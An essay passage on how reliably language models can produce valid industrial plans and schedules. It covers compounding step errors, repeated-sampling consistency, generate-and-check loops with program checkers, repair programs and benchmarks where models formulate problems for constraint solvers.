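Even a small error rate seems enough to make a long plan fail. *When Can LLM Reasoning Reliably Reuse Intermediate Results?* (2026) formalizes this argument. If each of N steps fails independently with probability ε, and one failed step ruins the result, the plan succeeds with probability (1 − ε)^N.

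| Validity of each step | 50 steps | 500 steps |
|---|---|---|
| 99% | 60.5% | 0.7% |
| 99.9% | 95.1% | 60.6% |
| 99.99% | 99.5% | 95.1% |

By this formula, a 500-step plan would be valid 99.9% of the time only if the model made about one error in 500,000 steps. *The Six Sigma Agent* (2026) uses the same calculation to argue that better models alone cannot make long business workflows reliable.

The formula assumes that errors are independent and that the model never corrects one, and neither assumption is safe. GPT-5 produced a valid elevator plan of 1,729 steps. If each step had a 99% chance of being valid, the formula would put the chance of a valid plan of that length at about one in 35 million. *Beyond Exponential Decay* (2025) points out that a transformer processes its own earlier output at every step, so its errors are not independent.

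Wan, Nourian and colleagues (2026) tested the formula in *APIFlow-Bench* on 19 models that carried out chains of up to 20 jobs in simulated business software. The models completed 93% of the jobs when each job was given separately. Multiplying each model's success rates gave a predicted completion rate of 41.4% for the 20-job chains, but the models completed 74.4%, not counting two chains that none of them could finish. Part of the gap comes from the grading, which checks only the last job and the earlier jobs it depends on. Wan and colleagues attribute the rest to correlation, since a model that handles the early jobs in a simulated environment tends to handle the later ones too.

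Errors can also cluster on particular steps. Pushkin and Abbé (2026), in *LEAD*, gave models the full strategy for two puzzles and had them make one move at a time. In the Tower of Hanoi, where the player moves a stack of disks between pegs, errors were rare on every move. *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (2025) completed more than a million moves of this puzzle by having models vote on each one. In Checkers Jumping, where two rows of pieces have to change places, the model was almost always right on most moves but wrong more than half the time on a few. Voting doesn't help on those few moves because the model keeps making the same mistake.

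Looking ahead helped more. On a version with 168 moves, OpenAI's o4-mini succeeded in 16% of runs with voting alone and 56% when it also wrote out the next eight moves wherever its votes disagreed. Looking ahead helps because a wrong move often leads to a contradiction soon afterwards. Reasoning models can do something similar within a single answer by drafting a plan, working through its consequences and revising it before writing the final version.

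In a factory, the hard steps might be those where two parts need the same oven within their time limits. Such conflicts recur, so a model could make the same mistake every day. A repeated mistake would be easier to find in testing than a random one, but running the model again would not fix it.

### The same question sixteen times

Testing a model repeatedly shows how misleading a single score can be. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 models on simple questions that most people can answer, such as counting objects in a picture or following a short rule, in groups of four close variants. The Google researchers sampled six answers to each variant and estimated how often a model would answer all four correctly four times in a row.

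The best five models were right 96% to 98% of the time on one try, but averaged only 85.8% when all 16 answers to the same question had to be right. Claude Opus 5.5 fell from 91.2% to 63.0%. The best model, GPT-6.2 Astra, fell from 97.8% to 92.4%. If its errors had been independent across tries, it would have fallen to about 70%, so its failures are concentrated on a few questions. Across all models, about half of the shortfall came from questions that a model got wrong every time and half from questions that it sometimes got right.

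These figures probably overstate the problem for planning. The researchers chose questions that earlier models had failed, and 73% of the wrong answers came from misreading images. On mathematical and rule-following questions, which are closer to planning, GPT-6.2 Astra reached 98.3% for all 16 answers. However, each question is much smaller than a schedule, which may require hundreds of such operations.

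Wan and colleagues found similar gaps on longer tasks. With five attempts per task, each of the 19 models succeeded at least once on 85% to 92% of the tasks, but the share on which all five attempts succeeded ranged from 42% to 86%. The difference between these models would hardly matter to a user who can choose the best of five answers, but it would matter in a plant that carries out the first answer.

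### What longer reasoning buys

Kelly and colleagues also ran the models at different levels of reasoning effort. On mathematical and rule-following questions, high effort raised Gemini 4 Carbon's score for 16 correct answers from 55.1% to 97.5%. Over all questions, Claude Sonnet 5.5's score rose from 35.3% to 67.6%. Gemini 4 Neon did not improve at its highest setting, though it used more than twelve times as many tokens. Claude Haiku 5.5 reached its output limit before answering in 2% of attempts.

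In Lee's experiments, longer tasks took more tokens and led to more errors. The 27-billion-parameter model wrote about 240 tokens for each rearrangement and answered every case with 8, 16 or 32 rearrangements correctly. With 256, it got only one of four sequences right. A higher output limit would not have prevented these errors, because the model never reached the limit.

In a longer test, five people swapped rooms 1,000 times. Three of ten models, including Claude Sonnet 5.5, gave the right final rooms in all five documents by reasoning alone. Claude Sonnet 5.5 typically needed about 27,700 reasoning tokens. Nemotron 3 Ultra used up its limit of 32,768 tokens on every document without giving an answer. *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking* (2025) found that the older Gemini 2.5 Pro spent fewer tokens on very long puzzles, as if it had stopped working through them once the solution would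 no longer fit.

Lee then asked the models only to list the swaps and had a program keep track of the rooms. All seven models that took both versions of the test solved every document this way, and Sonnet's median time fell from 136 to 10 seconds. A conventional program that recognised the fixed sentence pattern also solved every document without a language model. Reasoning can therefore replace exact bookkeeping up to some document length, but a program does the same work faster and doesn't start to fail as documents get longer.

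### Hard problems are hard for solvers too

Another argument comes from complexity theory, where a method counts as fast if its running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the problem's size. Finding the shortest job-shop schedule is NP-hard, so a fast method for every case would also give fast methods for thousands of other problems that nobody knows how to solve fast. Deciding whether a classical planning problem has any plan is PSPACE-complete, which is probably harder still. Most theorists believe that no fast method exists for either problem. If they are right, a language model can't solve every large case correctly, however well it is trained, because it does a limited amount of calculation per token and writes a limited number of tokens.

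The same theory applies to solvers. When Abgaryan and colleagues used one to create training examples, they gave it three minutes per packing problem and discarded the problems it did not finish. Wallrath's solver had a limit of 30 minutes per schedule. The theory is also about worst cases, and a plant's daily problems may be much easier. Complexity alone is therefore no reason to prefer a solver.

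A solver can return a valid plan, a proof that none exists, or "unknown" if it runs out of time. Jain and Wetter used such results to replace the unsolvable problems in their benchmark. A language model can also write that no plan exists, but it generates that claim token by token, just as it would an invalid plan, without an exhaustive search to support it. A checker can't easily verify the claim, because it would have to rule out every possible plan.

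### Principle and degree

Most of the weaknesses above are matters of degree. Models lose track of states, get sums wrong and invent names less often when they reason at length, and fixed lists of names can eliminate one type of invention. The effect of compounding errors also varies with how rare the errors are, where they cluster and how many the model corrects.

A language model alone can't guarantee a valid schedule, because the standard formula for turning its scores into probabilities never gives a token a probability of exactly zero. An invalid token therefore stays possible unless a program removes it, as Liu and colleagues do by setting its score to minus infinity. Common settings also cut off unlikely tokens, but the valid token may be among them. Always taking the most likely token makes the output more repeatable, but the repeated schedule can still be invalid. Training that rewards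 valid schedules makes them more frequent without ruling out invalid ones.

A language model could still make no errors on one plant's problems. Kalai and colleagues describe a database with a calculator that makes no errors on a limited set of questions. Engineers can check that database entry by entry, but they have no comparable way to inspect the billions of parameters in a language model. Testing can only show that the model's error rate is probably below some value.

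## Can a checker make generated plans reliable?

If a program tests every plan before a machine carries it out, a plant doesn't have to rely on the language model being right. In this approach, called generate and check, the model proposes plans until one passes. The check guarantees that any plan that passes is valid, which a language model alone can't do, but it doesn't guarantee that the model will produce such a plan or that the plan will be a good one.

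### Why no invalid plan gets through

One round of the loop has four steps.

1. The model receives the equipment, the rules and the goal, and writes a plan in a fixed format.
2. A program reads the plan and calculates every value that the rules refer to, such as the end of each operation and the total power at each instant.
3. The program compares these values with every hard constraint.
4. If it finds no violation, the loop releases the plan. Otherwise it lists the violations in a new prompt, and the next round begins. After a fixed number of rounds, the loop stops without a plan.

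A checker is correct if it accepts a plan only when the plan satisfies every rule it tests, and full if it tests every hard constraint. The loop releases only plans that the checker has accepted, so if the checker is both correct and full, every released plan satisfies every hard constraint and the loop is sound. This holds regardless of the model. It would hold even if a program chose operations at random, though almost none of its plans would pass.

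The proof depends on how engineers build the rest of the system. The machines must carry out exactly the plan that passed, so no model may reword it afterwards. If the rounds run out before any plan passes, the loop must return nothing. The Vyas and Mercangöz system that kept its last proposed path would have broken this condition if that path was invalid.

A checker does not make the loop complete, because a model that proposes the same invalid plan in every round never finds a valid one, even if valid plans exist. Liu and colleagues calculate that if attempts are independent and each is valid with probability p, the loop needs 1/p attempts on average, and the chance that at least one of n attempts is valid is 1 − (1 − p)^n. With five attempts, that chance is 99.5% if p is 65%, 41% if p is 10%, and 5% if p is 1%. Real attempts are rarely independent, though. Tso and colleagues got identical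 answers when they repeated tasks, and a model that misreads a rule can fail on the same problem in every round.

### The loop on two parts

In the earlier example with two parts, a glued part may wait at most 3 minutes for the oven, and the power limit keeps the drill and the oven from running at the same time. Suppose the model first proposes the earliest-start schedule and then makes the most obvious fix after each report from the checker.

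| Round | Part A in the oven | Part B: drill, glue, oven | Checker's report | End |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 7–17 | 4–9, 9–11, 17–25 | B waits 6 minutes; 15 kW from minute 7 to 9 | 25 |
| 2 | 7–17 | 4–9, 15–17, 17–25 | 15 kW from minute 7 to 9 | 25 |
| 3 | 7–17 | 17–22, 22–24, 24–32 | No violation | 32 |

The loop releases a 32-minute schedule, five minutes longer than the best one. Delaying part A by two minutes in round 3, as in the best schedule, would have led to 27 minutes. The report in round 2 fits both repairs equally well because it identifies the two operations that overlap but not which one should move.

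An engineer can push for shorter schedules by adding a deadline as another rule and lowering it each time a schedule passes. Once the loop has found a 27-minute schedule, the next deadline is minute 26, which no schedule can meet. A solver can prove this, but the model in the loop can only propose schedules that break one rule or another. The schedule from round 2 meets the deadline but exceeds the power limit, and the 27-minute schedule misses the deadline. The checker reports each violation correctly, but no number of these reports proves that the deadline is impossible. When the rounds run out, the engineer can't tell whether no valid schedule exists or the model failed to find one.

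### LLM-Modulo

Kambhampati and colleagues proposed the best-known version of this loop in February 2024 and named it LLM-Modulo, loosely after satisfiability modulo theories. Like an SMT solver, the loop proposes candidates and rejects those that fail, but its language model can repeat a plan that has already failed, which the solver can't do.

The case for an outside checker was based on how poorly the models of the time planned alone. In the group's tests, on average, about 12% of GPT-4's plans ran without an error and reached the goal. On 600 Blocksworld problems in ordinary language, the best model, Claude 3 Opus, solved 59.3%, but no model solved more than 4.3% when the names were deceptive. Newer models do far better in later tests, so the argument for a checker now depends more on its guarantee than on these early scores.

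Two follow-up papers apply the design to everyday planning. In *Robust Planning with LLM-Modulo Framework* (2024), a control program collects the critics' objections to a travel plan and sends them back until all critics agree or ten rounds have passed. *Robust Planning with Compound LLM Architectures* (2024) extends the tests to four kinds of task, each built to include all the information needed for a valid solution. Requests in a plant often lack some of this information. If an operator forgets to mention a delivery date, no checker can test whether the plan meets it.

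### A model as the checker

Language models can be unreliable checkers, although using one would save the work of writing a checker. Kambhampati's group tested GPT-4 on graph colouring, where connected points must have different colours. GPT-4 was no better at verifying colourings than at producing them, and its results got worse when it criticised its own answers and tried again. It sometimes produced a correct colouring, failed to recognise it and went on to a wrong one.

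This evidence is old, and there are reasons to expect newer models to check better than they plan. Kalai and colleagues proved that generating is at least as hard as judging, which supports that expectation. But even a good checker can let invalid plans through. Suppose a model writes invalid plans 35% of the time, and a second model accepts every valid plan but also 10% of the invalid ones. Out of 1,000 plans, 650 valid and 35 invalid ones pass, so about 5% of the accepted plans are invalid. To reduce that share to one in 1,000, the second model could miss only about one in 540 invalid plans.

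The calculation also assumes that the two models' errors are unrelated. In ConstraintBench, six models from three suppliers made project tasks too short in the same way. A model that misunderstood durations while planning would probably accept the same mistake while checking.

Language models can still help build the checker, for example by drafting the description of actions for experts to correct. The experts make these corrections once, whereas a model that judges every plan can make a new mistake each time.

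### State machines

Vyas and Mercangöz tested the loop in 2025 on two tasks from plant operation. In the first, they represented a plant as a state machine, a set of operating states with a list of permitted transitions between them. The model had to find a path from a faulty state to normal operation. One agent followed the proposed path and noted any transition not on the list, and other agents turned the failure into a new prompt. The state machines were randomly generated, with 4 to 25 states and 4 to 300 transitions. The paper gives the total as 180 machines, but its results cover ten sizes with 20 machines each, which makes 200.

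| Model | Valid on the first attempt, by size | Valid within five retries, by size |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 80–100% | 100% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 70–100% | 100% |
| Llama 3.2 (3 billion parameters) | 25–95% | 30–95% |

Retries corrected every error the two OpenAI models made, usually averaging less than one retry per machine. They barely helped Llama, whose success rate on the largest machines rose from 25% to 30% even with an average of 3.6 retries.

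The task was easier than its size suggests. The largest machines contain 300 of the 600 possible transitions, so the faulty state leads directly to normal operation about half the time, and a detour through one other state is almost always possible. A plant with interlocks permits far fewer transitions. A standard path-search program would also have found the shortest path in each machine or reported that none existed. Even for machines this dense, 180 successes without a failure are consistent with a failure rate of up to 1.7%.

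After a failure, the new prompt told the model to avoid the paths it had already tried, but most retries repeated one of them. Vyas and Mercangöz attribute this to poor instruction following rather than hallucination, because the models had complete and unambiguous information. A program could reject repeated paths immediately, but it could not make the model produce a new one.

### Heaters

The second task was to hold the average temperature of two small heaters at a target while a fan cooled one of them. A language model proposed the power for each heater. Other agents checked whether the average temperature moved closer to the target and whether each power was between 0 and 0.3 watts. Vyas and Mercangöz compared this system with a PID controller, the standard feedback formula in industry, which sets the power from the current error, its accumulation over time and its rate of change.

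They ran the comparison on real heaters and on a digital twin. The table gives the average temperature error in degrees.

| Controller | Real heaters | Digital twin |
|---|---|---|
| PID | 0.76 | 0.21 |
| GPT-3.5 | 1.03 | 0.62 |
| GPT-4o | not tested | 0.82 |
| GPT-4o-mini | not tested | 1.29 |
| Llama 3.2 and Llama 3 (8 billion parameters) | not tested | 1.88 and 2.12 |

GPT-3.5's error was 35% larger than PID control's on the real heaters and about three times as large on the twin, so the paper's abstract is generous in describing the performance as similar. The newer GPT-4o made smoother adjustments than GPT-3.5 but had a larger error and needed more retries.

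The models mostly made mistakes in the physics. In one case, a model gave both heaters the same power although one was already hotter, and that heater overheated. In another, the model ignored heat lost to the air. A third calculation covered the whole 30-second period in a single step instead of many small ones. The resulting errors grew with time. Between second 3 and second 30, the correct equation gives a temperature rise of about 0.5 degrees, while the model predicted 3.7.

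These predictions matter because the prompts ask a language model to calculate what temperature a setting would produce. A test that accepts settings based on such a prediction is only as accurate as the prediction. Checking the power limit does not have this problem, since a program can compare 0.25 with 0.3 without any physics.

### Retries while the plant keeps running

Each retry takes time, and a plant keeps running while the model writes. On the real heaters, an answer took 34 seconds on average and up to 73 seconds. By then the temperatures no longer matched the ones in the prompt, because the heaters had kept running on the previous setting. The mismatch caused further retries. On the digital twin, Vyas and Mercangöz paused the simulated plant while the model worked, and answers took 12 seconds on average.

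The state-machine task was faster, averaging under 5 seconds for both OpenAI models. Reasoning models generally take longer, and a full schedule is much larger than a path of a few states.

The delay matters most after a breakdown, when parts may already be between two operations. If part B has just left the glue station, a 73-second answer uses 40% of the part's 3-minute limit, and two such rounds use 81%. The model would need to plan from the state the plant will be in when the answer arrives, not its state at the time of the request.

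A plan can also become invalid during the loop if a machine stops or a buffer fills. The final check should therefore use fresh data, and a time limit for the whole loop is more useful here than a limit on the number of retries.

### Stronger checkers in 2026

Newer systems keep the loop but test plans more thoroughly. *Logic-Based Verification of Task Allocation for LLM-Enabled Multi-Agent Manufacturing Systems* (Lim, Tavakkoli Anbarani and colleagues, Pennsylvania State University, 2026) addresses assembly by several robots. A language model breaks a product request into tasks, assigns them to robots and states which tasks must precede others. The plan still allows many orders, because two robots may work at the same time or either may go first. Even if each robot's tasks are safe on their own, some combinations can lead to a collision.

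The checker therefore goes through every state that the joint plan can reach. It represents each safety rule as a small state machine with a "violated" state. One type of rule requires event A to happen before event B, and another forbids C and D at the same time. If any possible order of events violates a rule, the loop rejects the plan and returns the sequence that causes the violation. In one example, a robot starts to move a part before the other robot has moved the part that must go first.

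Such rules would cover part of the two-part example. The power limit amounts to "never drill and cure at the same time", which is a rule of the second type. The 3-minute wait is harder to cover, because the rules specify only the order of events, not the time between them.

The guarantee depends on an expert confirming each safety rule after a language model translates it from ordinary language. Lim and colleagues say this limits the method where rules change often. They also assume that every request is achievable, so they exclude cases where the loop keeps retrying and stops without a valid plan. They leave open how reliably the retries produce a valid plan.

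*SafePilot* (Xu, Liu and Kong, 2026) combines two kinds of rules for robots and other computer-controlled machines. Some apply at a single moment, such as keeping a distance from an obstacle, and others cover the order in which things happen. If a task looks too hard, the system divides it into parts, plans each part and then checks the combined plan again.

Xu and colleagues also object to checking each step as the model writes it, because a permitted step can make the goal unreachable, as gluing part B too early does. Their system tests the complete plan, explains which steps broke which rule, and asks the model to rewrite the plan from the beginning. However, the language model also translates the rules into formulas, so the system can correctly enforce a mistranslated rule.

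A simulator can test rules that are hard to write as formulas. In *Retrieval-grounded robot program generation and simulation-based correction via Model Context Protocol* (2026), a language model writes programs for ABB robots using the manufacturer's reference manual and 106 tested examples from a vehicle company. The system runs each program in ABB's simulator, RobotStudio, and returns the errors to the model. *From Natural Language Intent to Executable Control* (2026) uses two levels of checking for systems with several components. A quick test checks the plan for contradictions before the computationally demanding step of calculating the control signals. Some conflicts appear only in that later step, and the failure alone doesn't show which planning decision to change.

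Robots that operate control panels need a check before they press anything, because one wrong switch can change the state of a whole plant. The survey *Towards Agentic Robots* (2026) lists one such system, MaCoPlanner, by Xin, Xu and colleagues. Its full title describes task planning that is compiled from manuals with a language model's help and verified for safety in advance. Manuals are a sensible source of rules because engineers can check the rules against the text, but a manual may omit later changes to the panel.

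Some designs give the language model less of the work. Vyas and Mercangöz asked models to find the paths through their state machines. *From Detection to Action* (2026), which also deals with recovery from plant faults, leaves path search, routine control, simulation and safety checks to conventional methods. The language model works with the paths that remain feasible, so part of the plan is already valid when the model receives it, and a checker has less to reject.

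### Repair instead of another attempt

A program can also correct an invalid plan instead of returning it to the model. In the method of Liu and colleagues, this repair program must turn every invalid solution into a valid one, leave valid solutions unchanged, and change a solution only in proportion to how badly it breaks the rules. For job shops, the program completes the list of operations and puts them in a consistent order. For deliveries, it splits a route that exceeds the vehicle's capacity.

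The third requirement limits how much quality the repair can cost. If v is the size of the violation, α is how far the repair may move the solution per unit of violation, and L is how much the cost can change per unit moved, then

cost after repair ≤ cost before repair + L × α × v

A small violation therefore costs little to fix, provided that small changes to a solution have small effects on its cost.

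In tests on seven kinds of problem, every repaired solution was feasible. Without the repair program, 94% of round trips and 85% of delivery routes were feasible. A single attempt produced job-shop schedules 9.2% longer than the reference solutions on average, and choosing the best of several attempts reduced this to 7.0%. Untrained GPT-4o produced feasible schedules for 7% of the same job shops. But Liu and colleagues trained their model on solutions from conventional solvers, so a plant copying the method would first need a good solver to produce the training data.

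In a plant, the repair program is the limiting factor, which has to do a solver's work once there are deadlines and maximum waits. If the two-part example has a deadline at minute 26, no valid schedule exists, so no repair program can meet the first requirement.

### What a correct check can still let through

A checker's guarantee covers only the rules and data it contains. The survey *Industrial Agentic AI* (2026) lists what an industrial system's verification layer may test, including parameter ranges, equipment states, process dependencies and physical consistency. If engineers had left out the power rule in the two-part example, the schedule from round 2 would have passed.

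A wrong unit can have a similar effect. One published prompt for the heater experiment instructs the agent that tests the power to accept values from 0 to 30, although the limit is 0.3 watts. The 30 is probably a percentage of the heater's full power of 1 watt, and a separate instruction refers to the correct limits, so the error may have been harmless. But a checker that applied the 0 to 30 range to a value in watts would allow up to a hundred times the power limit.

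Engineers can find such errors by testing the checker on deliberately invalid plans, as Albrecht and colleagues did, with at least one plan for every rule. This shows whether the checker applies the rules it has. To find missing rules, engineers have to compare the checker's rules with other sources, such as manuals, interlock lists, past incidents and plans that operators refused to carry out.

A checker with a complete set of rules can still approve an unsafe plan if its data is wrong. *Scaling Trusted Autonomy* (2026), on verifiable robots, defines a plan as valid only within its model, which represents the physical state as a list of true statements. By the usual convention, any statement missing from the list counts as false. On the conveyor described earlier, a carrier may move only to an unoccupied segment. If a sensor fails to register an idle carrier, the list doesn't show its segment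 as occupied, so the checker treats the segment as free and approves a move that ends in a collision. A more cautious checker would approve the move only if a sensor confirmed that the segment was empty.

A simulator adds its own errors. In the heater experiment, the same type of PID controller had an average error of 0.21 degrees on the digital twin and 0.76 degrees on the real heaters. Part of the difference arose because starting conditions and the surroundings varied between laboratory runs, but they vary in a factory too. A plan that stays within a temperature limit by half a degree on a twin like this one could easily exceed it on the real equipment.

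Engineers can allow for this by making the checker's limits stricter than the plant's. If their power estimates may be wrong by 1 kW, the checker in the two-part example should enforce 13 kW instead of 14. The 27-minute schedule would still pass, since it draws at most 11 kW, when one part is curing while the other is being glued. With a 4 kW margin, the limit would be 10 kW, so the checker would reject that schedule and the plant would need one that doesn't overlap these operations. Wider margins make accepted plans safer but leave fewer acceptable plans for the model to find.

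## Does using a solver remove the errors or move them?

Unlike a checking loop, a solver can prove that a request is impossible, and it can't return a plan that breaks a rule in the problem it receives. But someone still has to turn the plant's rules into that problem, and if a language model does this and makes a mistake, the solver can't detect it.

Earlier systems already had this weakness. Vieira da Silva and colleagues describe LLM+P, a 2023 framework in which the model translates a request into a PDDL problem file, people supply the domain with the permitted actions, and a classical planner computes the plan. MIT's *Researchers teach LLMs to solve complex planning challenges* describes a more ambitious system, LLMFP, in which the model chooses the variables and constraints, writes the code that calls the solver, and revises the formulation if the result looks wrong. The revision step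 is also meant to add rules that people leave unsaid, such as that a coffee company can't ship a negative quantity of beans. LLMFP succeeded in 85% of its tests on nine kinds of problem, compared with 39% for the best competing method. According to MIT, any mistakes come from the formulation, because the solver gives the right answer if its inputs are correct.

### From machine descriptions to a plan

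In the Hamburg system, conventional software generates the SMT problem from a capability model, a machine-readable list of each machine's functions with their inputs, outputs and limits. Engineers can reuse this model for every request.

Köcher and colleagues explain the method with a vehicle whose transport function moves a part from one position to another. The user or the solver sets the target position. The encoding holds the state before and after any action at each time point. If the solver selects the transport at a given time point, the rules require the part's position to match the vehicle's before the action and the target after it. The solver, Z3, searches for values that satisfy all the rules, and the functions it switches on form the plan.

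Equipment suppliers may use different names for the same workpiece, so the software also has to link those names. Otherwise, the solver would treat the part that leaves the conveyor and the part that enters the drill as unrelated objects. The published method also treats every function as instantaneous, so the solver chooses the steps and their settings but doesn't produce a schedule. It couldn't represent the 3-minute limit before the oven in the two-part example.

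The language model works before and after the solver. Vieira da Silva and colleagues divided its work among six agents, each with its own instructions and tools. The agents classify the request, look up machine functions, start the solver, explain the result, and propose and carry out changes. A person has to confirm the goal before planning starts and approve changes to the capability model.

The group tested the system on a modular production line in its laboratory. A case counted as a success only if every run met all the criteria.

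| Type of test | Cases | Runs per case | Successful cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions about the plant | 10 | 1 | 9 |
| Requests with a valid plan | 4 | 5 | 4 |
| Impossible requests | 4 | 5 | 3 |
| Requests that need a change to the capability model | 5 | 5 | 5 |

In one of the last five cases, a user reported a defective conveyor. After approval, the system removed it from the capability model and found a plan that used other equipment. All 20 runs of the four solvable requests were free of errors, but even if the runs were independent, that result would be consistent with an error rate of about 14%.

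### A repair that lost a step

The request for a 2 mm drilling depth also included transport to station 15, which the conveyor couldn't reach. The part was at station 3, and the conveyor could take it as far as station 7. In two of the five runs, the system proposed station 3 as the new target.

This proposal removes the conflict because the part is already at station 3. The solver therefore left out the transport and returned a plan that was valid for the changed request but not what the user wanted. The approval step could have prevented this only if the person remembered that station 3 was the starting point, since changing 15 to 3 looks as reasonable on a screen as changing 15 to 7. The missing transport would be easier to notice if the system showed the resulting plan next to the original request before asking for approval.

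The same request was also among the five cases that needed a change to the capability model, and the system passed all five. A run passed if the system applied the approved change and the solver then found a plan. A plan without the transport would meet both conditions, so the score doesn't show whether users got what they asked for.

### Loud and silent errors

Some errors in solver-backed planning are obvious because the program crashes or returns nothing, so operators know they have no plan. Others can go unnoticed because the solver returns a valid answer to the wrong problem, as in the two runs that lost the transport.

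The two-part example shows how hard a silent error can be to notice. Suppose a model formulates every rule correctly except the 3-minute limit on the wait between gluing and curing. The solver could then return the schedule in the right-hand column.

| | All rules | Without the 3-minute rule |
|---|---|---|
| Part A: drill, glue, oven | 0–4, 4–7, 9–19 | 0–4, 4–7, 9–19 |
| Part B: drill, glue, oven | 4–9, 17–19, 19–27 | 4–9, 9–11, 19–27 |
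| Longest wait before the oven | 2 minutes | 8 minutes |
| Makespan | 27 minutes | 27 minutes |
| Solver's report | optimal | optimal |

The two schedules have the same makespan because the drilling and curing operations take 27 minutes one after another, with or without the missing rule. Part B's gluing can start at any time from minute 9 to minute 17 without delaying anything. Only a start at minute 14 or later keeps the wait within 3 minutes, but without the rule the solver can choose an earlier start. It reports 27 minutes and a proof of optimality for both schedules.

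Leaving out the power limit instead would shorten the schedule to 25 minutes. An engineer who knows that the drill and the oven can't run together might find that number suspicious, but leaving out the 3-minute rule doesn't change any number the solver reports. A checker that takes its rules from the same formulation would also accept the schedule.

### How often models formulate the problem correctly

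*Agentic AI-Assisted Modeling for Production Scheduling* (Sánchez-Fernández, Pernas-Álvarez and Crespo-Pereira, October 2026) measured formulation and coding separately. Three language models received a plain-language description of a scheduling problem and the layout of a database with the plant's data. Each had to write a program for CP Optimizer, IBM's commercial scheduling solver. The models wrote 162 programs for six problems, and each program ran once, without corrections.

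The six problems get harder from first to last. In a bottling plant, cleaning times depend on which flavour comes next, and capping must start the moment filling ends. A machining workshop has due dates, and a moulding plant shares three operators among eight presses. The other three problems are set in a warehouse cell where vehicles bring pallets to a picking station. The basic version has one vehicle, and the next adds limited stock, so the program must also decide how many items to take from each pallet. The hardest has two vehicles, two robots and a buffer with five places.

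A program counted as correct if it ran without errors and its result matched that of a reference program written by the researchers. The researchers then corrected the coding errors in the failed programs, without changing the formulations, and ran them again.

| Problems | Programs | Correct as written | Correct after coding fixes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bottling, machining, moulding, basic warehouse cell | 108 | 49.1% | 97.2% |
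| Warehouse cell with limited stock | 27 | 18.5% | 44.4% |
| Warehouse cell with two vehicles and two robots | 27 | 0% | 14.8% |

The models formulated the four simpler problems almost perfectly but often made mistakes in the code. Their formulations of the two hardest problems were usually wrong. Two of the three models, GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, date from 2025, so newer ones would probably do better.

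The 97.2% may still be too high, because the test compared only the final value of each schedule, such as its makespan. The two-part formulation without the 3-minute rule would pass this test. The two low figures may be too low, because the researchers had not proved that their reference results for the two hardest problems were optimal. Every program also had only 60 seconds to run, so a correct formulation that led to a slow search would count as wrong.

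Of the 104 programs that failed, 89 failed visibly, stopping with an error message or giving no usable output. Another 14 found no schedule, and one reported a result better than any valid schedule could achieve. Correcting the code made 63 of them right but also exposed problems that the crashes had hidden. Programs that returned a valid but worse schedule than the reference rose from none to seven, and those that found no schedule rose from 14 to 27.

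Nine coding errors caused no error message, and seven of them were the same mistake. In CP Optimizer, an operation can be optional, and if the solver leaves it out, its start time counts as zero. Some programs required that start time to equal another time in the schedule, which made the whole problem unsolvable whenever the operation was left out. In a plant, the operator would read that no schedule exists and could not tell from the message whether the request was actually impossible.

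Dividing the work reduced the coding errors. A single call to a language model got 8 of 54 programs correct as written. An agent that could look up the solver's documentation got 18 right, and a pair of agents, one for the formulation and one for the code, got 32. Sánchez-Fernández and colleagues report that the pair took about six minutes per problem and that each generated model cost roughly US$0.30 to US$1. The setup had much less effect on the formulations, which were correct in 77.8% of cases with either agent setup and 68.5% with a single call.

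### SCHEDBench with a solver

Sharma and Sharma built SCHEDBench to test direct generation, but for some problems they also had models write programs for Google's free CP-SAT solver. Each model read a short guide to the solver and wrote its program in a single response, without being able to run or correct it. Sharma and Sharma report results for 300 job-shop and project-scheduling problems.

The table shows six of the 13 models. A program that ran could still fail to produce a valid schedule, either because its schedule broke a rule or because the solver found no schedule.

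| Model | Valid, direct generation | Valid, solver code | Program failed to run | Ran, no valid schedule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 4.7% | 56.7% | 21.0% | 22.3% |
| GPT-5.5 | 57.0% | 53.3% | 5.0% | 41.7% |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.3% | 51.7% | 18.3% | 30.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 8.3% | 35.0% | 24.3% | 40.7% |
| Qwen 3.5 27B | 23.7% | 21.7% | 62.7% | 15.6% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 22.0% | 12.0% | 74.3% | 13.7% |

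Ten of the 13 models produced more valid schedules with solver code than by direct generation, and three produced fewer. GPT-5.5 improved mainly in schedule quality. The valid schedules it wrote directly were typically 36.7% longer than the best known ones, but at least half of the valid schedules it produced with solver code matched the best known result.

GPT-5.5 also wrote the most reliable code, with only 5% of its programs failing to run. However, 41.7% of its attempts ran without producing a valid schedule. Some of these programs may have needed more than the solver's four-minute limit, but the others contained a wrong formulation or a copying error. An agent that can run its own code will correct most crashes. The remaining errors produce no error message, so a system whose programs never crash may still state the problem wrongly in a large share of cases.

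### A language with seven statements

A solver's programming interface offers many ways to make a mistake, so Sharma and Sharma designed a much smaller language, SDDL, for scheduling problems. It has only seven kinds of statement, and a fixed program translates them into solver code. Part B of the two-part example looks roughly like this:

```
resource("drill")
resource("glue")
resource("oven")
resource("power", capacity=14)
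task("drill_B", machine="drill", duration=5, demands={"power": 6})
task("glue_B",  machine="glue",  duration=2, demands={"power": 2})
task("oven_B",  machine="oven",  duration=8, demands={"power": 9})
before("drill_B", "glue_B")
before("glue_B", "oven_B")
no_overlap("oven")
```

With SDDL, the model only has to copy the data and recognise what kind of rule each sentence describes. The small model Qwen 3.5 27B produced valid schedules for 55.3% of the 300 problems this way, close to the best results of much larger models. The share of attempts that failed to run fell from 62.7% to 16.0%. Qwen scored 96% on job shops, 53% on projects with a choice of modes and 17% on projects without one. The even weaker Devstral Small 2 rose from 7.0% with solver code to 28.3% with SDDL.

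Sharma and Sharma examined 40 failures with SDDL and could explain 36 of them. In 19, the model had listed every task but dropped or garbled rules about their order. One program for a project with 30 activities had every duration and resource right and lacked only two "before" lines. Such an error triggers no error message, and the solver may overlap two tasks that should run in sequence. Another program mixed up "Waste Removal Planning" and "North Waste Removal Planning" and referred to a task it had never declared. This error was easy to detect because the translation program couldn't find the task.

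A small language can also cause silent errors. None of SDDL's seven statements can express a maximum wait, and "before" only sets the order of operations. A model could translate the two-part example into SDDL without a mistake and still get the schedule with the 8-minute wait. The translation program should therefore let the model report a rule that SDDL can't express, so that the model doesn't have to drop the rule silently.

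### PDDL from a team of agents

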